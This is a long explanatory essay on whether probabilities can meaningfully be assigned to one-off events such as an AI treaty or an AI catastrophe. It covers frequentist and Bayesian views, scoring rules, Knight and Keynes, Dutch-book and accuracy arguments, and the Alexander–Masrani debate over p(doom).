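# Whether ordinary probabilistic reasoning applies to humanity's choices and to advanced technology

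## What the sceptical claim says, and the probability theory it disputes

Probabilistic reasoning means judging how likely uncertain things are and acting on those judgements. Almost everyone reasons this way about weather, illness and elections, but many of the same people think it does not work for what humanity will decide or what a powerful new technology will do. The disagreement has become most visible over artificial intelligence, where some researchers estimate the probability of a catastrophe and others think any such estimate is meaningless.

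A woman packs an umbrella because the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. The same week, she consents to surgery after her surgeon puts the risk of a serious complication at 5%. But when asked how likely it is that the major powers will sign a treaty limiting advanced AI within ten years, or that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, she says nobody can put a number on that. She may be right, but her reply could mean at least four things, and telling them apart takes some probability theory.

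### Frequencies and credences

The surgeon's 5% starts out as a frequency, the share of cases in a series in which an outcome occurs. One in twenty past patients who had this operation had the complication. Those patients are the reference class, the set of past cases to which the surgeon compares the new one. The base rate is the frequency of the outcome within that class, here one in twenty.

Somebody has to choose the class. A car insurer might start with all drivers in a customer's city, then narrow the class by age and type of car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the case of a man who wants to know his chance of living to 80. He belongs to the classes of males, non-smokers, and philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname, and the share who reach 80 presumably differs between these classes.

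To use the surgeon's figure, the patient must also apply what is true of the class to her own single operation. Richard von Mises, who held that probabilities are frequencies in endlessly long series, rejected that step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, on his view, the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person.

Someone who does take the step ends up with a credence, a degree of belief in a claim expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A person who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the basic rule that credences across a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, may not be negative and must sum to 1. Her credence in no rain must therefore be 0.2. The rule concerns only how her beliefs fit together, so she could satisfy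 it and still be badly wrong about the weather.

### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another holds. The usual definition is

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is greater than 0.

For a fair die, the probability of a 1 given an odd number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3.

Conditions matter a good deal in the AI case because a single probability of catastrophe usually depends on several of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% if the major powers sign a treaty and 10% if they do not, and gives the treaty a 25% chance. Her overall probability is 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 8%. A friend who accepts both conditional figures but gives the treaty a 75% chance gets 4%. Nobody could tell from the 8% and 4% alone that the two disagree only about diplomacy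 and not about the technology.

Bayes' rule governs how a credence should change when evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability that the claim is false, so that a 30% chance of rain is odds of 3 to 7. In this form the rule is one multiplication:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

The prior odds are the odds of a claim before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A factor above 1 supports the claim, a factor below 1 counts against it, and a factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

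Orloff and Bloom (2022), in their MIT course notes *Bayesian Updating*, work through a screening test for a disease that 0.5% of people have. The test comes back positive for 99% of people with the disease and 2% of people without it. A person picked at random has prior odds of having the disease of 0.005 to 0.995, or 1 to 199. A positive result has a Bayes factor of 0.99/0.02, or 49.5. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives posterior odds of about 1 to 4, and dividing those odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of about 20%. Although the positive result is strong evidence, the person still probably does not have the disease, because it is so rare.

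In this example the prevalence of the disease supplied the prior. Bayes' rule does not supply one, and there is no prevalence to look up for an AI treaty or an AI catastrophe. Bayesians, who take credences and this rule as the core of good reasoning, disagree about how to choose a prior in such cases. The subjective school permits any starting credences that are consistent with one another, while the objective school adds further requirements, such as spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to favour one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of the priors, and much of the dispute about AI is about priors.

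### From a probability to a decision

Expected utility connects credences to action. Utility measures how good or bad an outcome is for the person deciding. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a woman rates the nuisance of carrying an umbrella at 1 and of getting soaked at 10. At a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected nuisance of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she should carry it. At 5% the expected nuisance is 0.5, so she should leave it. The two options are equal at 10%. She doesn't need to know whether the chance of rain is 27% or 33%, and a very rough estimate may be enough to tell her whether it is above or below 10%.

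### How to grade a forecast

Neither rain nor dry weather proves a 30% forecast of rain wrong, but an observer can check a long run of forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, the events she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and so on.

Calibration alone is a low bar. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone. Forecasters therefore also use scoring rules, formulas that grade a probability once the outcome is known. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote from the US Weather Bureau that the verification of forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, and put much of the trouble down to the lack of an agreed scale of goodness. The score that now bears his name is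 the squared distance between forecast and outcome. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives it for a yes-or-no question as

Brier score = (Y − q)²,

where q is the stated probability and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is −ln(q) if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm. In both of these versions a lower score is better.

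| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

The two scores differ most for rare events. When an event happens that one forecaster put at 1% and another at 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, but their logarithmic scores are clearly different. A forecaster who said 0% receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Of two well-known forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

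Both scores are proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a proper rule as one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes 30%. If she reports 30%, her expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she reports 10% or 50% instead, it worsens to 0.25. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score. Under that rule, her expected penalty is 0.42 if she reports 30% but only 0.30 if she reports 0%, so she does better by pretending to be certain.

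### Four claims that sound alike

A person who says "Nobody can put a number on that" may be making any of four claims. Each needs different evidence, and someone who loses the argument over one can still hold the next.

The most radical claim is that no such probability exists. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a blog post written against this view, illustrates it with an urn. If the urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the chance of drawing white is 40%, and anyone can check by drawing balls. There is nothing similar to sample for a 45% chance that people will land on Mars before 2050. In our example, the governments concerned will either sign an AI treaty by the deadline or not, and this happens only once, so there is no series of cases for the number to be a share of. The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes are usually cited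 for views of this kind. A workable account of probability that covers single events, and explains why a sensible person should be guided by it, would refute the claim. Accurate forecasts alone would not, since the sceptic can grant that the numbers are useful and still deny that they are probabilities. Astral Codex Ten offers to call them "shmrobabilities" in that case and keep using them in exactly the same way. If the sceptic's reason for denying a probability to the treaty applies equally to her own operation, she cannot consistently accept the surgeon's 5% either.

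A more modest sceptic accepts that the probability exists, or at least that a credence makes sense, but says that nobody can estimate it usefully. The evidence is usually how widely the estimates vary. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that AI researchers' figures for catastrophe run from 0 to 99% and beyond, and asks what we would think of cardiologists who read the same scans and disagreed that widely about heart failure. Forecasters could refute this claim by answering many questions of the relevant kind and scoring better, on the Brier or the logarithmic rule, than someone who always said 50% or always quoted a base rate. The hard part is finding questions similar enough to count as relevant. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* observes that a forecaster with a fine record on elections who announced that aliens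 would land within a year would persuade nobody, because we have no reason to think the skill carries over.

That last essay, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is mainly about a third claim, that estimates may serve private judgement but should not justify coercive public policy, meaning rules that restrict what people may do. A company may plan around its own hunch that AI has a 10% chance of ending badly without giving reasons. A government that forbids developers to release their AI models openly because of the same 10% estimate owes them an explanation they could not reasonably reject. A method of estimation that met this standard would answer the objection, as would showing that governments already rightly restrict people based on estimates that are no better grounded. AI as Normal Technology treats the objection as an empirical one that could in theory stop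 applying.

Finally, someone may object to saying the number aloud. The usual target is "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause a catastrophe. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, calls the term "actively harmful" because people use it to mean different things and argue past each other. One speaker means the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, and another means the chance that we die shortly after superintelligence arrives. King adds that the number has become a sign of group membership, and that explicit probabilities sound odd to most listeners, who then dismiss the unfamiliar worry along with the odd way of talking. King accepts probabilities for such events and worries about AI, so this claim is very different from the first. It would be refuted if people who hear a figure understood the speaker better, and argued more to the point,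 than people who hear "it's risky", because the harm would then be absent or outweighed. *In partial defence of p(doom)* begins to make that reply, from experience and without data. Its author asks employees of AI companies for their number because an answer below 1% and an answer of 80% call for entirely different conversations.

In practice, writers move from one of these claims to another. Cosmos Institute begins by calling probabilistic reasoning indispensable wherever outcomes can correct it, then makes three arguments against figures for the probability of extinction. The first, that such a figure has no reference class and so describes only the speaker's state of mind, belongs with the denial that a probability exists. The second, that nobody can adjudicate between rival figures, belongs with the denial that anyone can estimate it. The third, that such figures should not steer billions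 of dollars or government policy, belongs with the objection to their use in policy. A reader could accept the third argument and reject the other two.

### What sets these questions apart

Sceptics of every stripe need some reason to treat the treaty and the catastrophe differently from the rain. They appeal to three features.

One sceptical argument is that extinction caused by AI lacks precedent. Meteorologists can forecast tomorrow's weather from records of many similar days. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. *AI as Normal Technology* rejects them all and calls such an extinction "an event like no other", though it concedes that the difference is one of degree.

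Another is that the outcome depends on our own choices. A weather forecast does not change the weather, but the people who will decide on a treaty can read forecasts of what they will do and change course.

The remaining feature is dependence on knowledge that nobody yet has. Whether engineers can build a machine far more capable than people, and whether they can keep control of it, depends on future discoveries.

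The features do not always occur together. An AI treaty would resemble past arms-control agreements, but it is hard to forecast because it depends on people's choices. An asteroid strike large enough to end civilisation has no precedent in recorded history, yet astronomers can estimate its probability from thousands of smaller impacts because they understand the physical process. AI catastrophe has all three features. Astral Codex Ten accepts that this matters, but treats it as a matter of degree: we should trust a probability about AI less than one about a Mars landing or a president's impeachment, and trust either of those less than the chance of rain tomorrow. The woman with the umbrella thinks that somewhere along that scale the probabilities become meaningless.

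## Whether an event that happens only once can have a probability

The most radical sceptics say that an AI treaty has no probability at all. Most of the arguments for this view come from the mathematician Richard von Mises and the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. They disagreed about what probability is, but all three made concessions that matter for the treaty.

### Von Mises: no series, no probability

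In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a 1940 address, von Mises compared his theory of probability to the mathematical theory of electricity. He wanted it to describe observable facts about mass phenomena, such as games of chance or deaths in a large population.

Von Mises's theory starts from a kollektiv, an endless sequence of observations. As the sequence grows, the share of observations with a given result must approach a fixed value, which is the probability of that result. If someone uses a rule based on earlier results to select part of the sequence, the share in that part must approach the same value, so no betting system works. To find the chance of death at 40, for example, an observer follows a large group of healthy 40-year-old men and records a one for each man who reaches 41 and a zero for each who does not.

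A single event is not a sequence, so on this definition it has no probability. Von Mises refused to apply his theory to the question of whether Napoleon was a historical person or a solar myth, and he would have had to refuse to apply it to the treaty too. For the same reason, he denied that an individual person has a probability of death.

The philosopher C. D. Broad thought that von Mises defended this denial with an argument that supports a different point. In Broad's (1937) account, the argument was that Mr. Smith, who turned 40 that year, belongs to the classes of English men, English people and Europeans, that each class has a different rate of survival to 41, and that nothing singles out one class as the right one. Broad was right to separate the two points, because having too many candidate probabilities is a different problem from having none.

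Von Mises's position is consistent, but it implies that the surgeon's 5% can't apply to the individual patient any more than a probability can apply to the treaty. It is also a decision about how to use a technical term. He compared "probability" to "energy", which physicists define precisely and everyone else uses loosely, and he did not object to the loose use. Someone can therefore agree that the treaty has no probability in his sense and still have a credence in it. Yap notes in *Why Read "Probability, Statistics and Truth" by Richard von Mises Now* that Andrei Kolmogorov's theory supplanted von Mises's definition. Kolmogorov's axioms specify how probabilities must add up, but not whether they are frequencies, credences or something else.

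### Knight and Keynes: when nobody can measure the chances

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, argued that business profit comes from chances that nobody can measure. He thought measurable chances could not explain it, because a firm can pool many cases and treat the losses as a fixed cost, as insurers do. He therefore distinguished three kinds of probability. People calculate the chance of rolling a six from the symmetry of the die. They work out the chance that a building will burn from records of fires. But a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can only make an estimate, because there are too few similar decisions to tabulate. Knight called measurable chances "risk" and the rest "uncertainty", which economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

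The AI treaty looks like a clear case of the third kind, though Knight did not think the line was sharp. He wrote that nothing in experience is absolutely unique, so people can always form a class if they accept a loose enough similarity. One could even ask what share of factory extensions succeed. He also saw that perfect similarity would leave no room for probability, because men who were exactly alike and in identical circumstances would all die at once or all survive. Every statistical probability comes from a class whose members differ in ways that matter. A sceptic therefore has to argue that past arms treaties differ too much from an AI treaty, not just that they differ.

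Knight also described a second grouping, in which an observer puts the factory decision with other judgements by the same man, rather than with other factory decisions, and asks how often he turns out to be right. Knight thought that an "astounding number" of decisions rest on this kind of grouping, and that employers use it to decide whom to hire and what to pay. Modern forecasters do the same when they measure calibration. Even if there is only one AI treaty, a forecaster who gives it a 40% chance can group that forecast with hundreds of others made at 40% on different subjects.

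When only a single instance is at issue, Knight wrote, "there is no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty". The person turns his opinion into a fraction and treats it like any other probability. Knight thought that people rarely face a truly isolated case, since their gains and losses tend to offset each other over a lifetime. His one exception was a decision that puts a man's whole fortune or his life at stake, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would be the extreme version of that. The distinction between risk and uncertainty matters to an insurer, who can pool the risk of fires but not the risk of factory extensions. Nobody can pool the risk of extinction, whether or not its probability is measurable. So Knight supports the claim that a figure for AI catastrophe is not an objective probability, but he gives little support to anyone who refuses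 to act on such a figure.

In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), Keynes ranked things by how uncertain they were. Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy was slightly uncertain, and the weather was moderately uncertain. His examples of very uncertain things were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about these, and that there is no scientific basis for calculating any probability for them.

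Keynes's list includes both collective decisions and new technology, and a treaty on advanced AI would involve both. But he went on to say that people have to act anyway, and that they behave exactly as if they had multiplied each prospect by its probability and added up the results. He thought they did this partly to save face. In practice, he said, people assume that the present will continue, that current prices already reflect the future correctly, and that the majority knows better than they do. Beliefs with such a flimsy basis can collapse without warning, and he used this to explain sudden swings in investment.

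This is good evidence that people's probabilities for such matters are unstable, but it doesn't show that every number is equally good. Someone in 1937 who knew that little about the future could still have had good reason to think a European war more likely than a war between Denmark and Sweden. Keynes's earlier theory allowed for something like this by treating probabilities as logical relations, some of which nobody can measure.

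### Bets that lose whatever happens

Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage gave the main reply to Knight and Keynes. They took probability to be a person's degree of belief and showed how to infer it from that person's choices. Svetlova and van Elst (2012), in *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?*, write that Ramsey and de Finetti's method of deriving probabilities from betting behaviour seemed to make the debate about measurability obsolete.

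Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the major powers sign an AI treaty by the deadline and nothing if they do not. If a woman would be equally happy to buy or sell the ticket at 0.40, her credence that they will sign by then is 0.4. She doesn't need a series of treaties to have such a price, so she can have a credence in an event that happens only once.

Her prices for the two outcomes also have to add up to 1. Suppose her credence is 0.4 in "treaty" and 0.7 in "no treaty". She will pay 0.40 for a ticket on the treaty and 0.70 for a ticket against it, a total of 1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay out 1, so she loses 0.10 whatever the governments do. If her credences were 0.4 and 0.5 instead, someone could buy both tickets from her for 0.90 and collect 1, and she would again lose 0.10. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book.

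She is safe from this trap only if her two credences add up to 1. Call her credence in the treaty *a*, so that her credence in no treaty is 1 − *a*, and suppose that she buys *x* tickets on the treaty and *y* tickets against it, where a negative number means selling. Her gain is

(1 − *a*)(*x* − *y*) if there is a treaty, and −*a*(*x* − *y*) if there is not.

When one of these is a loss, the other is a gain or zero, so nobody can choose *x* and *y* to make her lose in both cases. Bayesians call credences that meet this standard coherent.

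Savage extended the approach from bets to decisions in general. If a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, she behaves as if she had a probability for every event and maximised expected utility. The axioms describe an ideal that many people do not meet. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg found that people would rather bet on an urn whose mix of colours they know than on one whose mix they do not. Svetlova and van Elst credit his paper with bringing Knight's distinction back into economics.

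Betting prices also cannot measure how likely someone thinks human extinction is. A ticket that pays 1 if humanity dies out is worth nothing even to someone who is 99% sure that it will, because she will not be there to collect. A ticket that pays 1 if humanity survives is worth the full 1 to her, because it pays in every case where she could use the money. She would therefore value the tickets at 0 and 1 whatever her credence.

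People can partly get around the problem of collecting on a bet about human extinction by paying in advance. A sceptic could give $1 now to someone who thinks extinction is possible, and she could promise to pay back more if humanity still exists in ten years. If her credence in extinction by then is 10%, the fair repayment, ignoring interest, is $1/0.9, or about $1.11. But ten years of ordinary interest could easily come to more than the extra $0.11, so small differences in how people value money now and money later would outweigh the effect of her credence on the repayment.

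### Accuracy without any bets

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce published an argument for coherence that does not depend on betting. It relies only on the idea that a person should want her credences to be close to the truth.

Suppose the same woman has a credence of 0.4 in "treaty" and 0.7 in "no treaty". We can add up the Brier scores of her two credences and compare the total with that of someone whose credences are 0.35 and 0.65.

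| Credences in "treaty" and "no treaty" | Total score if there is a treaty | Total score if there is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.850 | 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.250 |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.4225 + 0.4225 = 0.845 | 0.1225 + 0.1225 = 0.245 |

Lower is better, so the second person is more accurate by 0.005 whichever outcome occurs. The woman can see this without knowing anything about diplomacy.

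Each pair of credences can be drawn as a point on a graph, with "treaty" on one axis and "no treaty" on the other. The truth will turn out to be either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Coherent pairs lie on the straight line between those two points, and her pair lies slightly off it. Taking 0.05 off each credence moves her to the nearest point on the line, (0.35, 0.65). Since the Brier total is a squared distance, it follows from Pythagoras's theorem that this move lowers her total by 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 whichever outcome occurs. Once she is on the line, any move that brings her closer to one end takes her further from the other, so she cannot improve her total for both outcomes.

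Not every way of becoming coherent would make her more accurate in both outcomes. If she only cut the 0.7 to 0.6, she would be coherent, but her total inaccuracy would rise from 0.25 to 0.32 if there were no treaty. The result also depends on how we measure accuracy. If we add up the plain differences between credence and truth, both people score 1.3 if there is a treaty and 0.7 if there is not, so coherence no longer has an advantage. Forecasters also do better on this measure by pretending to be certain, so there are independent reasons to reject it. But a defender of the accuracy argument has to give those reasons, and much of the philosophical dispute is about whether they are good enough.

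Neither argument needs a repeatable event, and the accuracy argument works for extinction as well as for treaties. Together they answer the claim that a single event can't have a probability, if the sceptic accepts a credence as a probability. But they do not determine what the probability should be. Someone who gives the treaty 1% and its failure 99% is coherent, and so is someone who reverses those numbers. Svetlova and van Elst make the same point about Savage, whose model assumes that people have subjective probabilities and does not address where they come from or whether they are valid.

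### Alexander's case for giving a number

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made a less formal case in 2024, in the essay where he offers sceptics the word "shmrobability".

He first argues that words like "unlikely" are too imprecise. A team of experts might call it very unlikely that we will land on Mars, reach Pluto or reach the Andromeda galaxy before 2050, but these are plainly different degrees of unlikelihood. A space agency might act differently if the chance of reaching Mars is 5% than if it is 25%, yet "unlikely" covers both. Using whole percentages gives the experts about a hundred options instead of two or four. The same problem would arise if an AI company rated a risk "very low" in one report and "low" in the next. Readers could tell that the company had become more worried, but not whether the risk had gone from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 or from 1% to 5%.

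His second argument is that some people are measurably good at producing these numbers. He imagines Samotsvety, a successful forecasting team, putting the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%. The team's estimates are well calibrated, other good forecasters tend to reach similar ones, and the team revises them sensibly when news comes in. An oil company that used these estimates would do better over the years than one that picked numbers at random. Alexander thinks a number with all these properties deserves to be called the chance of the event.

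Critics also complain that a probability suggests more knowledge than the speaker has. Alexander replies that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows about them. He would give heads a 50% chance on a fair coin, and also on a coin he knows is biased but not in which direction. Ordinary answers also leave out how much the speaker knows. He would say that vaccines don't cause autism, because of dozens of excellent studies, and that drinking monkey blood doesn't either, although nobody has studied it. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask.

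This is right about the next toss, but the difference in knowledge affects the probabilities once a toss has been observed. Suppose the biased coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, with both equally likely. Before any toss, the chance of heads is 50%, the same as for the fair coin. If the first toss lands heads, the odds that the coin favours heads become 3 to 1, and the chance of heads on the second toss rises to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%, while for the fair coin it stays at 50%.

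So a single number may be enough for someone who has to bet now, but not for someone deciding whether to wait for more evidence. Knight similarly thought that a businessman makes an estimate and then separately estimates how far to trust it, and that both affect what he does. Alexander's advice to ask the speaker works well in conversation, but is harder to follow when a newspaper prints a figure for AI catastrophe without the reasoning behind it.

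### The critical rationalist reply

Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, and Ben Chugg, a doctoral student in statistics, are among Alexander's most persistent critics. They host the podcast *Increments* and are critical rationalists, followers of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people make guesses and then look for errors in them. They object to putting numbers on beliefs when there is nothing to count, but not to Bayesian statistics, which Masrani has used in his own research.

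Masrani made the case in a 2020 letter, *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, which answers essays by Alexander. He takes an example from the philosopher Toby Ord, who started from the expert community's view and estimated a roughly one in two chance that AI will outperform people at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines another expert replying that he has read the literature and the chance is 0.00001%. He says nobody has learned anything from this exchange, because any number can be defended in the same way, and he wants to hear the arguments instead.

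He is right that the two numbers cannot settle the matter, and coherence does not help, since both experts could be coherent. But people usually exchange numbers to find out whether they disagree and by how much. Alexander treats "this scientist gives it 20%" as the same sort of statement as "this scientist believes it". A listener can learn from either statement that there are arguments worth looking up, but still needs to look them up.

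Masrani's most interesting argument is that a good calibration record measures the forecaster and not the future. In 2019, Alexander had made 37 predictions at 80% confidence, of which 31 came true, and 17 at 90%, of which 16 came true. Masrani agrees that this is a good record, but he says we could have learned the same thing by asking Alexander a few hundred pub quiz questions and how confident he was of each answer. A war in Korea in the next ten years would be a single event, so in Masrani's view there is nothing about it to measure.

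A Bayesian can accept nearly all of this. On the Bayesian view, a credence is a fact about the person who holds it, and someone deciding whether to prepare for a war in Korea benefits from advisers who are right about 80% of the time when they say 80%. But as the pub quiz shows, someone could be well calibrated about literature and geography and hopeless about Korea, so a forecaster's record has to come from similar questions. Deciding which questions are similar enough raises the reference class problem again, this time about the forecaster.

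Masrani also rejects the betting argument because it assumes that people are rational in a particular way, and he says psychologists have shown that they are not. But the argument is meant to show how incoherent beliefs can lose someone money, not to describe how people think. He is more convincing when he denies that feelings of confidence come with exact numbers attached. If a woman has no price at which she would be equally happy to buy or sell the ticket, she has not provided a number to use as her probability.

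Masrani's alternative to expected utility is to think of options, look for objections to each one, and choose whichever survives. Alexander had imagined a president who hears that an alien craft is about to land and must judge, at least roughly, what is likely to happen. Masrani replies that the president would think up several plans and reject the bad ones. The president might put the military on alert, but would reject alerting the banana plantations because it would accomplish nothing.

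The method usefully encourages people to invent new options. When a friend asked Masrani whether to quit his job, he suggested part-time work or a leave of absence, which a calculation comparing only quitting and staying would not have produced. But the objection to alerting the banana plantations is itself a judgement that aliens are unlikely to want bananas. Criticism can remove obviously useless plans, but suppose two serious ones remain, and one works better if the visitors are hostile and the other if they are friendly. It is hard to see how the president could choose between them without asking whether the visitors are more likely to be hostile or friendly.

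*Is P(Doom) Meaningful?*, a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, made it clearer how much the two sides differ. Masrani would not say whether the chance of human extinction within a century was above one in a million, because he considers such numbers meaningless. Chugg said that any figure he gave would vary wildly from day to day and that he would not bet on it. He also contrasted nuclear war with asteroid strikes, for which scientists have counts and a physical theory. Yet he worried about conflicts that "increase the likelihood of nuclear war", and Masrani said that he was confident about the future now but would not have been during the Cuban missile crisis.

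These are judgements of more and less, and enough of them can narrow down a number. We can ask someone whether a treaty is more or less likely than drawing a white ball from an urn of 100 balls, and vary how many are white. If she thinks the treaty is more likely than a draw from an urn with 39 white balls and less likely than a draw from one with 41, her credence is about 40%. If she can only say that it is somewhere between 20% and 60%, she has an imprecise probability, a range instead of a single value. Chugg's description of his own figure fits a wide range better than no view at all.

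### Does total ignorance mean 50%?

Alexander also claims that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. Masrani and Chugg replied to the 2024 essay in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, where they call it "insane" to let 50% mean both that two outcomes are equally likely and that the speaker has no idea.

The claim relies on the principle of indifference, the objective Bayesians' rule of spreading credence evenly over the possibilities. The answer depends on how people divide up those possibilities, so the chance of a treaty can change even when nobody has learned anything new about diplomacy. If the possibilities are a treaty and no treaty, each gets 50%. If they are a treaty with inspections, a treaty without inspections, and no treaty, each gets a third, and the chance of a treaty is 67%. If they are a treaty, talks that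 fail, and talks that never begin, the chance of a treaty is 33%.

The same mistake is easy to make with coins. A Mathematical Association of America review of von Mises's work gives the example of someone who tosses two coins and lists the outcomes as zero, one or two heads. If she treats the three as equally likely, each gets a probability of one third, but real coins give one head about half the time. Anyone can find out which list of outcomes to divide evenly by tossing coins, but nobody can run such a test for the treaty.

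Alexander's own example seems to avoid the problem, but only because of how he sets it up. He imagines an unknown process with two groups of outcomes, and he has arbitrarily named one group "heads" without revealing which. Suppose the first group has probability *p*. If he was equally likely to give the name to either group, the chance of heads is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is 50% whatever *p* is. So the 50% comes from knowing how he assigned the name. Nobody assigns the words "AI destroys the world" to one of two outcomes at random, so the same reasoning does not apply there.

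Knight agreed that a man who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls would have to bet as if the chances were even. But he said our confidence about a fair coin is justified by positive knowledge that there is no reason for it to fall one way rather than the other, not by ignorance.

Alexander's arguments about language and calibration do not depend on the 50%, and he says himself that nobody is totally ignorant about AI, since we know that most technologies have not destroyed the world. But the starting point matters when evidence is weak. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 2 in favour of a treaty would move someone who started at 33% to 50%, someone who started at 50% to 67%, and someone who started at 67% to 80%. A Bayes factor of 1,000 would move all three above 99%. The evidence about AI catastrophe is far too weak to make people with different priors agree in this way.

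The economist G. L. S. Shackle raised a related difficulty about outcomes that nobody has thought of. As Svetlova and van Elst explain, someone who considers five possibilities and then thinks of a sixth must lower the probabilities of the original five. If she divides her credence evenly, each falls from 20% to about 17%, although nothing in the world has changed. She could guard against this by reserving some credence for "something else". But the probability rules don't determine how much to reserve, and for a technology that does not exist yet, the right amount might be large.

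### The reference class problem is everyone's problem

The sceptic's remaining argument, that there is no correct class to put the treaty in, is right, but there is none for her operation either. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the difficulty Mr. Smith posed for von Mises affects every interpretation of probability that can guide what people do.

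People who define probability by counting equally possible cases have to decide how to divide up the cases, as with the two coins. Others think of it as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, but that tendency may differ between "an operation" and "an operation by this surgeon on a patient of this age". Those who treat probability as the degree to which evidence supports a claim have to say which evidence.

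A person can have a credence of 0.4 in an event without choosing a reference class for it. Hájek argued that an account this permissive does not explain why anyone should be guided by the number. The natural remedy is to require that credences match known frequencies, but the person then has to choose which frequency to use, just as von Mises did.

Hájek proposed treating conditional probability as the basic notion. On this view, Mr. Smith has no single probability of dying this year. He has one probability given that he is an English man and another given that he is a European, and the two do not contradict each other. This removes the puzzle about which one is real, but Hájek conceded that it leaves the practical question of which one to use.

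The woman from the first example has to answer that question about her surgery. Suppose the complication rate is 5% for all patients, 3% for patients her age and 8% for patients with her blood pressure. She can still make a sensible decision, because the figures are close together and each comes from thousands of cases. For the treaty, she might find that governments eventually sign 60% of the arms-control agreements they seriously negotiate, but only 10% of those that would restrict a technology they are still racing to develop. These figures are invented, but the contrast is realistic. She may well find a range from 10% to 60% too wide to be useful, but a poor estimate doesn't show that the treaty has no probability of being signed to estimate.

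## Whether we can put probabilities on our own collective choices

A bystander can estimate how likely the major powers are to sign an AI treaty, just as she can estimate other things people might do. But the head of one of those governments decides whether her own country signs. If a journalist asked her how likely she was to sign, a percentage would be a strange answer. Some sceptics think we are all in her position. They say that humanity will decide how fast to develop AI, so it should make that decision and stop estimating what it will do.

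Philosophers have argued about the one-person version of this since the 1970s, and some of their conclusions carry over to groups.

### Predicting what one is about to decide

In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn argued that a person choosing between several acts should have no credences about which of them she will choose. Isaac Levi became the best-known defender of this idea, under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, a diner deciding between red and white wine may have had a credence that morning about what she would order, and her husband may have one now, but she should not have one while she is making up her mind. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi rejected the common reading that she cannot have one. He thought that her credences could be perfectly coherent, but that they would be "a useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that plays no part in her decision.

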